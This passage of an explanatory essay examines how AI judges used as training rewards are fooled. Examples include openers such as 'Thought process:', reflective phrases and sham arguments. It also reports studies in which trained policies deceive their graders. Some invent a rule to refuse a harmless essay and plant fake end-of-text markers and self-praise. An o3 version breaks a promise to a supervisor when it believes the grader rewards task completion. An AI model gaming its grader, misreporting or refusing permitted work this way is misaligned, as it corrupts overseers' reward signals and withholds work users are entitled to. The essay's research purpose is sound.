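| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The question clearly plays a large part, at least in maths. But a judge that checked the reference against the question without solving the problem would produce the same result. Supplying a wrong reference would be a better test. A judge that solves the problem should then reject the empty response, because its own answer won't match the reference, while a judge that is just inclined to say YES should still accept it.

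The empty responses also differ from those of Cai and colleagues, who made judges slightly stricter by adding generic explanations to answers about images. Those responses contained an answer for the judge to assess. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the only answer the judge sees is the correct one in the reference, so a judge that mistakes it for the response's answer will mark the response correct.

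### The two remedies

Leaving out the question is the easier remedy, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for maths. They advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. They don't report how often a judge without the question rejects correct answers, even in maths. Qwen2.5-72B's 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, shows that the remedy doesn't always work.

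Some evidence from another task suggests that removing the question may reduce a judge's accuracy only slightly. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) predicted in advance that removing it would lower balanced accuracy by at least 10 points, but balanced accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.0%.

The second remedy is training. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical first sentence only restates the task, such as finding three kinds of average for a list of donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original set, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

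The trained judges almost never accepted the ten empty responses, none of which appeared among the training fragments. The 7-billion-parameter version had an average acceptance rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%. The 32-billion version averaged 0.8%, with a highest rate of 5.4%. The judges did not become too strict in general. The smaller one agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, and it scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that are given reference answers, compared with 94.2% for GPT-4o.

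However, most of the improvement probably didn't come from the fragments. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples alone, already averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The trained judges also use a different prompt, which may account for part of that drop. Adding the fragments lowered the average to 0.1%. Their main benefit was in the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

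In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that this remedy has been tested only offline. Zhao and colleagues tested the judges on a fixed list of phrases and didn't train a policy against those judges. A policy can try millions of responses, including ones that aren't on the list. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which researchers trained judges to reject a set of misleading tokens, then searched again and found other tokens that the trained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

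### Retests on newer judges

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) repeated this kind of test in November 2026 with 14 empty or misleading responses to 471 maths problems. The responses included "Thought process:", a lone opening brace ("{") and bare claims such as "True". Every judge had the reference answer.

| Judge | "Thought process:" accepted | "{" accepted |
|---|---|---|
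| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 86% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 3.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 1.5% | 0% |

The two newer models reject the best-known opener almost every time, so the old rates for reasoning openers don't apply to them. But Qwen3.6 accepts the brace more often than the much older Qwen model does. Perhaps its training covered the published phrases, or phrases like them, without teaching it the general rule that a response must contain an answer. Qwen3.8 seems to have learned something closer to that rule, since the only other response it accepted was "True", on 0.4% of problems.

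The figure for Qwen2.5-7B is also a reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of a model. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the same model accepted "Thought process:" on 24.2% of MATH problems and 14.7% of GSM8K problems when it gave one-word verdicts. The rate was several times higher in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used a different prompt and different problems.

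Lyu and colleagues also compared two small reasoning judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version of it that other researchers had trained to check answers. The extra training raised accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised acceptance of "Thought process:" from 37% to 61% and of "{" from 13% to 63%. Training a judge to be more accurate can therefore make it accept empty responses more often, presumably when the training examples include none.

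xVerify, with only 0.5 billion parameters, was the most resistant judge in the retest, accepting each response on at most 0.4% of problems. It is a discriminative verifier, which classifies the response instead of writing out an assessment. Gupta and Joshi report that in earlier work, verifiers that write out their verdicts were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers remained robust. If a judge only has to match an answer to a reference, a narrow classifier may be safer than a capable model that can do something other than compare the two.

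Lyu and colleagues turned thinking off for the two 2026 models in the retest, so it isn't clear whether Qwen3.6 would detect the lone brace with thinking on. They also tested only open models, so their results don't update the 2025 rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's judges.

### Reflective phrases between two answers

In another group of experiments, researchers give the judge two real answers and insert a phrase that imitates thinking. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, first tested whether the order of the answers affected the judge's choice. On four sets of preference tasks, where people had marked one of two responses as better, DeepSeek-R1 chose that response 81% of the time when it came second and 70% when it came first.

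Wang and colleagues suggested that reasoning models learn from texts that deliberate first and conclude later, and so take whatever comes last as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses being judged. They report that the phrase moved the judges' choices towards the second response, an effect they call "superficial reflection bias".

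The evidence that reasoning models are especially prone to this bias is weak. The test with the inserted phrase covered only DeepSeek models and only preference tasks. When the phrase was not inserted, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, leaned most towards the second response. It was right 89% of the time when the better response came second and about 55% of the time when the better response came first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data. They may be right, but the bias would then be a feature of the DeepSeek family rather than of reasoning.

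The same study includes a fairer comparison, between two reasoning models and related ordinary models. The researchers added a false claim that most people favoured the wrong option, which signals support without giving an argument. On preference tasks, the claim lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by an average of 32.5 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 20.5. Llama 3.3 lost 36.5 points, and a reasoning model built from it lost 27.8. The reasoning model therefore lost less accuracy in both pairs, though GPT-4o, an ordinary model, lost only about 7 points. On factual multiple-choice questions, the claim had little effect on any of the models.

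Invented endorsements from experts did more harm on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 lost 22 points and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, lost 11, but in the Llama pair the reasoning model lost more, about 20 points compared with 14. Deferring to a supposed expert may look reasonable to either kind of judge when a question is technical and the judge is unsure of the answer.

Largely the same researchers then ran a broader study. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested ten reasoning models and seven ordinary ones on eight sets of 100 tasks each. They put one of three phrases between the options: "wait" repeated several times, "Let me think." or "However, on the second thought." The wrong option always came second. Averaged over the three phrases, accuracy changed as follows:

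| Tasks | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 73.8% → 66.4% | 68.8% → 63.7% |
| Factual | 86.0% → 82.5% | 81.5% → 78.9% |

Reasoning models and ordinary models were both less accurate with the phrases. Accuracy fell about twice as much on preference tasks, where a judge has no fact to check, as on factual ones. But the reasoning models lost slightly less accuracy than the ordinary ones on both kinds of task, which is hard to reconcile with the study's headline claim that they are more vulnerable.

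The headline is based on a second measure, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the researchers inserted a phrase. The ordinary models were about 5 percentage points more stable than the reasoning models by this measure. However, the researchers set all the models to choose their words partly at random, and a reasoning model writes hundreds of words before its verdict, so some of its verdicts would probably change even if it saw the identical prompt twice. The study did not measure how often this happens. In a preliminary test with history questions, the phrase "let me think" hardly misled a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Although 26% of its verdicts changed when the phrase was inserted, its accuracy rose from 57% to 60%.

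The phrases may not push judges towards the second option. They may just confuse the judges, which would pull accuracy down towards 50% when there are two options. Because the wrong option always came second, a judge that guessed more often would show the same drop in accuracy as one that favoured the later option. The printed transcripts don't show which explanation is right. In two of the three examples, the judge with the inserted phrase still reaches the right answer, and in the third it chooses the option before the phrase.

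### Short sham arguments

Wang and colleagues also added short texts favouring the wrong option, this time placing them after both options and randomising the options' order. One kind was a single vague endorsement, such as a claim that most experts agree. Another was a few sentences of superficial analysis. The third imitated a change of mind, starting from the right answer and ending with the wrong one.

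On Truthy-DPO, a set of preference tasks about truthfulness, the longer texts persuaded judges less. Accuracy was 49% for ordinary models and 44% for reasoning models with the single endorsement, compared with 60% for both with the few sentences of analysis. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges responded mainly to the form of reasoning. On chemistry questions, the three kinds of text had similar effects.

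Chemistry produced the largest difference between the two groups. Before the additions, both were right on nearly four questions in five. With the sham arguments, the ordinary models averaged 41% and the reasoning models 57%. An average below 50% means that the ordinary models weren't just confused but were often following the false argument. This looks like good evidence that reasoning helps when a judge can check a fact, until one compares related models. These are averages over the three kinds of text:

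| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Truthy-DPO | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 51% / 55% | 33% / 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 53% / 60% | 33% / 32% |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 66% / 48% | 67% / 52% |
| GPT-5 chat model / GPT-5 | 60% / 70% | 65% / 62% |

DeepSeek-R1 resisted the false chemistry arguments far better than DeepSeek-V3, by 50 points, but o1 did 15 points worse than GPT-4o. Reasoning made no difference in the Qwen pair, and the reasoning model did no better in the other OpenAI pair. With 100 questions per set, gaps of a few points mean little, but the 50-point and 15-point gaps are too large to ignore. How a model learned to reason, or what else its developers trained it to do, may matter more than whether it reasons.

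Transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B show how a sham argument can enter a judge's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 repeats the claim that many experts prefer option A, writes that it needs to reason through the matter itself, and then ends by explaining why experts probably prefer A. QwQ-32B, given a flawed calculation of an energy value, copies the steps and writes that they seem consistent. Full but false derivations have the same effect on some judges, but a line or two was enough in these transcripts.

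Finally, Wang and colleagues tried warning the models with a prompt that asked them to reflect on their own reasoning. On chemistry questions with the inserted phrases, the prompt raised the reasoning models' accuracy by 4 to 10 points. On Truthy-DPO, it lowered their accuracy by as much as 8 points, which Wang and colleagues present as a sign that self-reflection can backfire. But that 8-point fall comes from a single model, o1-mini. With "However, on the second thought." between the options, adding the reflection prompt lowered o1-mini's accuracy from 99% to 20%, a drop so large that it may reflect a fault in the test. The other nine reasoning models averaged about 65% both with and without the prompt.

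## What policies learn when a reasoning judge trains them

In the experiments so far, most of the misleading responses came from researchers or from models that weren't rewarded for misleading a judge. But when the judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, training makes a policy more likely to repeat the kinds of response the judge accepts, including any misleading ones.

### How a mistake becomes a habit

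A common training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The policy writes several responses to the same question, the judge gives each one a reward, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of the words in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

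Suppose a policy answers the primes problem eight times. Two responses reach the correct 13/18, one makes the tidy case for 25/36, and five are wrong in obvious ways. The judge accepts the first three and rejects the other five. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484:

| Responses | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the judge made no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
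| Two correct | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| One convincingly wrong | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Five obviously wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The convincing wrong response gets the same advantage as the correct ones. The judge's mistake also reduces the correct responses' advantage from 1.73 to 1.29.

The effect is larger on problems the policy can't solve. If all eight responses are wrong and the judge accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, and the policy has no correct response to learn from. Judges miss more of the errors in strong solvers' work, so this may happen more often as a policy improves.

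A single false acceptance has little effect. If a judge's mistakes were random, correct answers would still receive higher rewards on average, and the mistakes would mainly slow training. A policy learns a bad habit when the judge reliably accepts a recognisable kind of wrong response. For example, if a policy's honest attempts are right 60% of the time and the judge rules correctly on all of them, they receive an average reward of 0.6. If the judge also accepts some trick 90% of the time, the trick receives an average reward of 0.9, and training will favour it.

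*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a compression problem. A judge reduces a long response to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. Training then pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty is

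π\*(response) ∝ π₀(response) × exp(reward ÷ β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use a version of this formula to show how sensitive a policy is to undeserved rewards. With β at 0.1, acceptance multiplies a response's odds against a rejected one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Accepted correct responses gain by the same factor, so the penalty keeps correct and convincingly wrong responses in their original proportion. That is some protection if the starting model often finds the correct answer, but very little if it rarely does.

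Agrawal and colleagues also prove a result about a simpler use of judges, in which a developer samples many responses and keeps one that the judge accepts. Let p be the share of responses that are correct. If the judge accepts every correct response, then with enough samples the chance that the chosen response is correct approaches

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × FAR)

If p is 25% and the false acceptance rate is 20%, the limit is 62.5%, no matter how many responses the developer samples. A judge that makes only false rejections has no such limit, though the developer needs to draw more samples.

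From this, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false acceptances cap performance while false rejections only slow progress. But the second claim holds only if the judge never accepts an incorrect response. If the judge in the example also rejected half of the correct responses, the limit would fall from 62.5% to about 45%. In GRPO, a correct response that the judge rejects usually gets a negative advantage, so training discourages it. A developer therefore can't make a judge safe just by making it stricter.

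### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues tested empty responses after a training run that is an extreme example of a policy finding a trick that earns reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as a judge with access to the reference answers. The training method was REINFORCE, which is older than GRPO and also makes rewarded responses more likely. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its measured distance from the starting model rose sharply.

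Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the remaining replies were similar openers. The judge accepted about 90% of these replies, probably far more than it would have accepted if a model of this size had answered the questions.

It isn't clear how the policy found the phrase. Elsewhere in the study, Zhao and colleagues told a model to "give your thought process" before the final answer. If the training prompt was similar, the starting model may have opened many of its real answers with the phrase, and the policy would only have had to learn to stop early.

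This collapse is weak evidence about reasoning judges, because the judge probably gave one-word verdicts. Reasoning had mixed effects on the same judge in the later tests, so it's unclear whether it would have prevented the collapse. The collapse was also seen in a single run, and Zhao and colleagues plot another run that didn't collapse.

Anyone who read a few outputs or looked at a graph of their length would have noticed this failure. It is harder to detect a policy whose outputs also satisfy the other judges a developer might consult.

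### Training against a gold-standard judge

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, ran the most direct test of what policies learn from reasoning judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge. It scored responses to ordinary user requests, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its scores.

The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of

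1 − (judge's score − gold-standard score)² ÷ 81

and −1 for an invalid score. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. Before it, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves without end.

The judges then provided the rewards for training three policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b served as the gold-standard judge and scored each policy on 1,000 requests that were not in the training data. If a policy's rewards from its own judge kept rising while its gold-standard scores fell, the policy had learned something that only its own judge rewarded.

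With every non-reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b came to rate the trained policies worse and worse, even though most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting model, using four penalty strengths with the largest judge, and none prevented the decline.

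Policies trained by the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also earned nearly the maximum from their own judges, but their gold-standard scores rose as well. The rise was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that the policies had discovered something. (A 1.7B reasoning judge did less well. Its policies declined too, though less severely than those of the non-reasoning judge of the same size.)

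Ordinary tests of the judges wouldn't have predicted these results. The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses, and how gpt-oss-120b rated the policies those judges trained. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
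| 14B, no reasoning, with written marking criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Fell, with severe reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the judges with long reasoning |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning (about 982 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

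The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet the policies it trained did far worse by that standard. Agreement on existing responses doesn't measure how a judge will score responses that a policy has learned to write specifically to get high scores from that judge.

### The successful policies were deceiving their judges

Liu and colleagues then read the policies' outputs. One user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits to change in order to succeed. The Llama policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge refused, citing a rule against writing essays that it had made up to fit the request. It then added an assessment praising its own refusal and tried to make the praise look as if it came after the response had ended. The policy used this strategy consistently across the 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected.

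The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the refusal 9 out of 9. In its reasoning, it treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the refusal was correct, and wrote, "There's no adversarial content." Its prompt instructed it to check for responses crafted to win a high score and to treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues reworded the prompt several times, adding warnings about this pattern, but the judge still didn't detect it.

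This is similar to adopting a false derivation. In the primes problem, the judge accepted one faulty premise, and the steps after it were sound. Here the judge accepted the premise that a rule banned essays. If that rule had existed, a polite refusal might well have deserved a high score.

But an essay request has no correct answer that a judge could work out and compare with the response, as it could compare 13/18 with 25/36. The false premise was also about the task rather than its subject, as when rewritten thoughts persuaded judges that a web agent's task meant something slightly different. The judge could still have checked the premise against the user's request, which contained no such rule. Its main failure was to treat a claim in the response as part of its instructions.

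Liu and colleagues didn't have people rate the outputs, so the experiment has no direct measure of their quality. But few people would probably give a top score to a refusal to write a harmless essay.

### The same deception on a public benchmark

To see whether the deception worked on another judge, Liu and colleagues used Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. They also tested a second Llama policy, which they had trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. These are the win rates, adjusted for the style of the responses:

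| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, judge comparing pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, judge scoring single responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

A model with 8 billion parameters nearly matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2025. For comparison, a 70B model from the same Llama generation won 36.4% of the creative writing comparisons and 8.2% of those on hard prompts. Without the adjustment for style, the policy trained on pairs won 99.2% and 97.2%, respectively.

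In the printed example, a user asked that policy for a Python script to save a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy attempted the task instead of refusing, then restated the request with extra demands that its own response met. It added detailed requirements for the headings, the wording and the exact code, and repeated them as though the user had written them. It also praised its own answer and inserted false end-of-text messages throughout the response.

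On hard tasks, GPT-4.1 is prompted to write its own answer before judging the two responses. That answer should have been an independent check, but here it used the policy's script and followed the invented requirements. GPT-4.1 then marked down o3-mini's response for ignoring those requirements. The policy's script calls a screenshot function that the video library doesn't appear to have, so running the code would probably have exposed the problem.

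Telling a judge to solve the task first doesn't guarantee an independent check if it can already see the response. The single-response policy did much worse on hard prompts than on creative writing, where GPT-4.1 doesn't have to write its own answer. The tasks and baseline models also differ between the two sets, so the instruction may not be the reason.

### What the judges' reasoning contributed

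Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to reason at length to train stronger policies. They measure strength by gold-standard scores from gpt-oss-120b, and among the 8B judges that imitated that model, longer reasoning led to higher scores. But the most successful policy they examined got its high scores by deceiving gpt-oss-120b.

Reasoning alone didn't make a judge effective for training policies, either. Liu and colleagues trained two judges with reinforcement learning only, rewarding them for matching the gold-standard scores without showing them the reasoning behind those scores. These judges reasoned before scoring and agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as the successful 4B judge did. The policies they trained still learned to raise the judges' scores at the expense of gold-standard scores, as policies trained by non-reasoning judges did. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge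 without extra training also produced little improvement.

The judges that trained the most successful policies had learned from long examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that these examples provided more detailed guidance than scores alone. The examples could also have taught the smaller judges to make the same mistakes as gpt-oss-120b. A policy that learned to exploit those mistakes would then deceive both the judge that trained it and gpt-oss-120b.

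These explanations are compatible. The slow gains before step 700 may have been real improvements, and the deception may have developed later. Human ratings of the policies at each stage would help settle this. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, so the weakness wasn't limited to the smaller judges and gpt-oss-120b, the model they imitated. However, both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from OpenAI, and neither is recent.

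Every fine-tuned judge ended up giving very high rewards to the policies it trained, but the reasoning judges with long training examples changed what the policies had to learn to earn them. A policy trained by a non-reasoning judge found a strategy that worked only on that judge, so a second judge could reveal the problem. The Llama policies trained by reasoning judges found strategies that also worked on stronger judges, which is arguably worse for a developer who relies on a second language model to catch reward hacking.

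The failure of non-reasoning judges is the firmer finding, since it recurred with four sizes of judge and three starting policies. The detailed evidence of deception comes from two policies, both based on Llama-3.1-8B, and the policies based on Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard. All the findings depend on one gold-standard judge, one family of trained judges and one collection of requests. The experiment shows that reasoning judges can teach policies to deceive, but it is too early to conclude that they generally do.

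### Training judges on convincing wrong solutions

If training a policy reveals a judge's weaknesses, a developer can use what the policy finds to train a better judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. Their judge, or verifier, scored each solution without writing reasoning. The policy, or prover, had to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role.

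A program checked the answers, so the training could reward each role separately. If the verifier scored a solution above the average for that problem, the prover received a reward proportional to the score, positive if the solution suited its role and negative if it didn't. Solutions with below-average scores earned −1. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture of correct and wrong solutions, including those from earlier provers.

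Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that were as convincing as correct ones. To check that the verifiers had become more robust, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to fool them. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

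The largest verifier, which was the same size as the prover, did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, but they also say that their training settings may not have suited a verifier that large. If they are right about similarity, using one model as both policy and judge adds risk.

The wrong solutions also changed. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single, subtler flaw, such as an equation that misrepresented a sentence in the problem. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check each solution became less accurate at judging the wrong ones, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this was a pilot study with design flaws. The verifiers became harder to fool, but the solutions that still fooled them were more like the coherent mistakes that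 strong solvers make naturally.

In another experiment, the prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score, much as in ordinary training with a judge. Kirchner and colleagues ended each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The problems were easy enough for the prover to solve, but it had learned to write convincing solutions instead of correct ones because they scored higher. When later verifiers trained on the earlier failures, the decline in accuracy generally took longer to appear, and some verifiers of intermediate size prevented it for the full 8,000 steps.

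This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one set of easy maths problems and from judges that don't reason. The method also needs an answer key to label the convincing but wrong solutions for the verifier. Liu and colleagues had none for essays and advice, and their gold-standard judge would have labelled the deceptive refusals as excellent.

Agrawal and colleagues applied a related idea to judges that score each step of a solution. On a benchmark of individual steps, one such judge, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted about 69% of the wrong steps and rejected 5% of the correct ones. Two judges that write out a check before scoring accepted about 49% and 26% of the wrong steps, but rejected 17% and 48% of the correct ones. The judges had different training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

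Agrawal and colleagues put much of the leniency down to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used collection, 73% of the steps are correct, although only 14% of the solutions are correct throughout. A judge trained on those steps one at a time can do well by accepting most of them. They instead trained on pairs consisting of a correct and an incorrect next step, with the loss

−log σ(score of correct step − score of incorrect step)

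where σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The loss is high whenever the incorrect step scores as well as the correct one or better.

Presenting later steps of a solution too early produced more incorrect steps that looked plausible. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root might appear before the algebra that leads to it. This increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without any new human labels. The share of wrong steps that the judge accepted fell from 69% to 47%.

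That is a large improvement, but the judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong steps. Many of the added examples were true statements in the wrong place. They should help a judge notice when an argument skips something, which is useful because judges readily fill gaps. They seem less suited to teaching it to recognize a false step in the right place, as in the argument for 25/36.

### Learning to side with the grader

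The policies in these experiments may have learned particular tricks by trial and error, without any general understanding of their judges. A more capable model could instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They call it reward-seeking and define it as sensitivity to beliefs about what the grader rewards.

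It is hard to tell whether a model is acting to help the user or to satisfy the grader, because its behavior is the same either way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore used thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, to teach two copies of a model opposite things about the grader. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently in a predictable direction.

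The experiments used four versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Most tests involved conflicting preferences about trivial coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Since neither style is better, the model's choice showed whose preference it was following. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader's preference more strongly than earlier ones, whether the conflicting preference came from the leadership, users or European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little between versions.

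Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

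The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken the promise at about the same high rate before it saw the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had a similar pattern.

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as failures. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code and would fail an unfinished task, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues say they selected the transcripts they print, so this one doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

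Models that had learned to cheat on their tests also became more sensitive to the grader's preferences. When choosing between two coding styles, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. This suggests that reward hacking can make models follow the grader's preferences more broadly, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

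The o3 results come from one training run and cover coding and honesty tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results. They use "grader" to mean any automated process that scores a model's work, which for coding tasks is often a set of unit tests, so their study isn't a test of reasoning judges.

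It does suggest how a judge's weakness could affect responses beyond those that training rewarded. A policy that has learned that its grader accepts well-presented arguments could write such arguments for problems it has never seen, whereas one that has learned only to refuse essays would keep doing that. Nobody has shown that the Llama policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment had learned anything so general, and a fixed habit would explain their outputs just as well. One way to find out would be to give those policies new beliefs about their judge, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

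## Tests of judges that check answers independently

If a judge accepts a wrong answer because it followed the response's derivation, working out its own answer first should help. A judge that had already written 13/18 for the primes problem could have compared that with 25/36. But just telling a judge to do this has worked poorly so far. Qwen2.5-72B still missed more of the strong solvers' errors when prompted to solve each problem first, and GPT-4.1 copied the invented requirements into its "own" answer from a response it could already see.

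### Committing to an answer first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) provides the best test of a stricter version. The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school maths questions from GSM8K in a short fixed format with its thinking mode off, which limited its accuracy to about 20%. The same model judged the responses without a reference answer, and the policy was trained on pairs of its own responses, one that the judge had accepted and one that it had rejected. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the policy's accuracy didn't change.

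Zhou then had Qwen3-4B judge the trained policy's responses in several ways:

| How the judge rules | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the response directly | 91% | 3.5% |
| Same, with an instruction to solve the problem and reject if unsure | 72% | Not reported |
| Writes its own answer first, with the response in view, and accepts only a match | 1.2% | Not reported |
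| Solves the problem without seeing the response and accepts only a match | 1.0% | 3% |

The first and last rows cover all 1,319 test questions. The middle two cover only 128, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. When the judge answered first, its answer was right 97% of the time, so the judge probably rejected few correct responses. Llama-3.1-8B improved similarly. After committing to an answer, it accepted 3.5% of wrong responses and, by calculation, rejected about 5.5% of correct ones.

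Zhou concludes that committing to an answer before using the response makes the difference, since the model and the visible text stayed the same. But other things changed too. The ordinary judge replies with a score followed by an explanation, in at most 256 tokens, and Zhou seems to have added the instruction to solve the problem to that same format. If so, the judge had to give its score before writing any working, and may never have solved the problem. The judge that commits first also has to reject any answer that differs from its own, so it can't rationalize the difference. The experiment is good evidence for having the judge actually solve the problem and then compare answers strictly, but weaker evidence that an instruction to solve first fails when the format lets the judge follow it.

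A short argument explains why the strict version works. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the response, the judge accepts a wrong response only when it makes the same mistake itself. Therefore

FAR ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on the problems that the response gets wrong)

Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason, so the ceiling is about 7%. The 72% in the second row is about ten times that, so that judge can't have been comparing the response with an independent solution. The actual rate of about 1% is below the ceiling because two models that both get a sum wrong often get different numbers. They would agree far more often on a multiple-choice question with three options.

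The same rule has a cost on the other side. A judge that accepts only matches rejects every correct response to a problem that it gets wrong itself:

FRR = 1 − (judge's accuracy on the problems that the response gets right)

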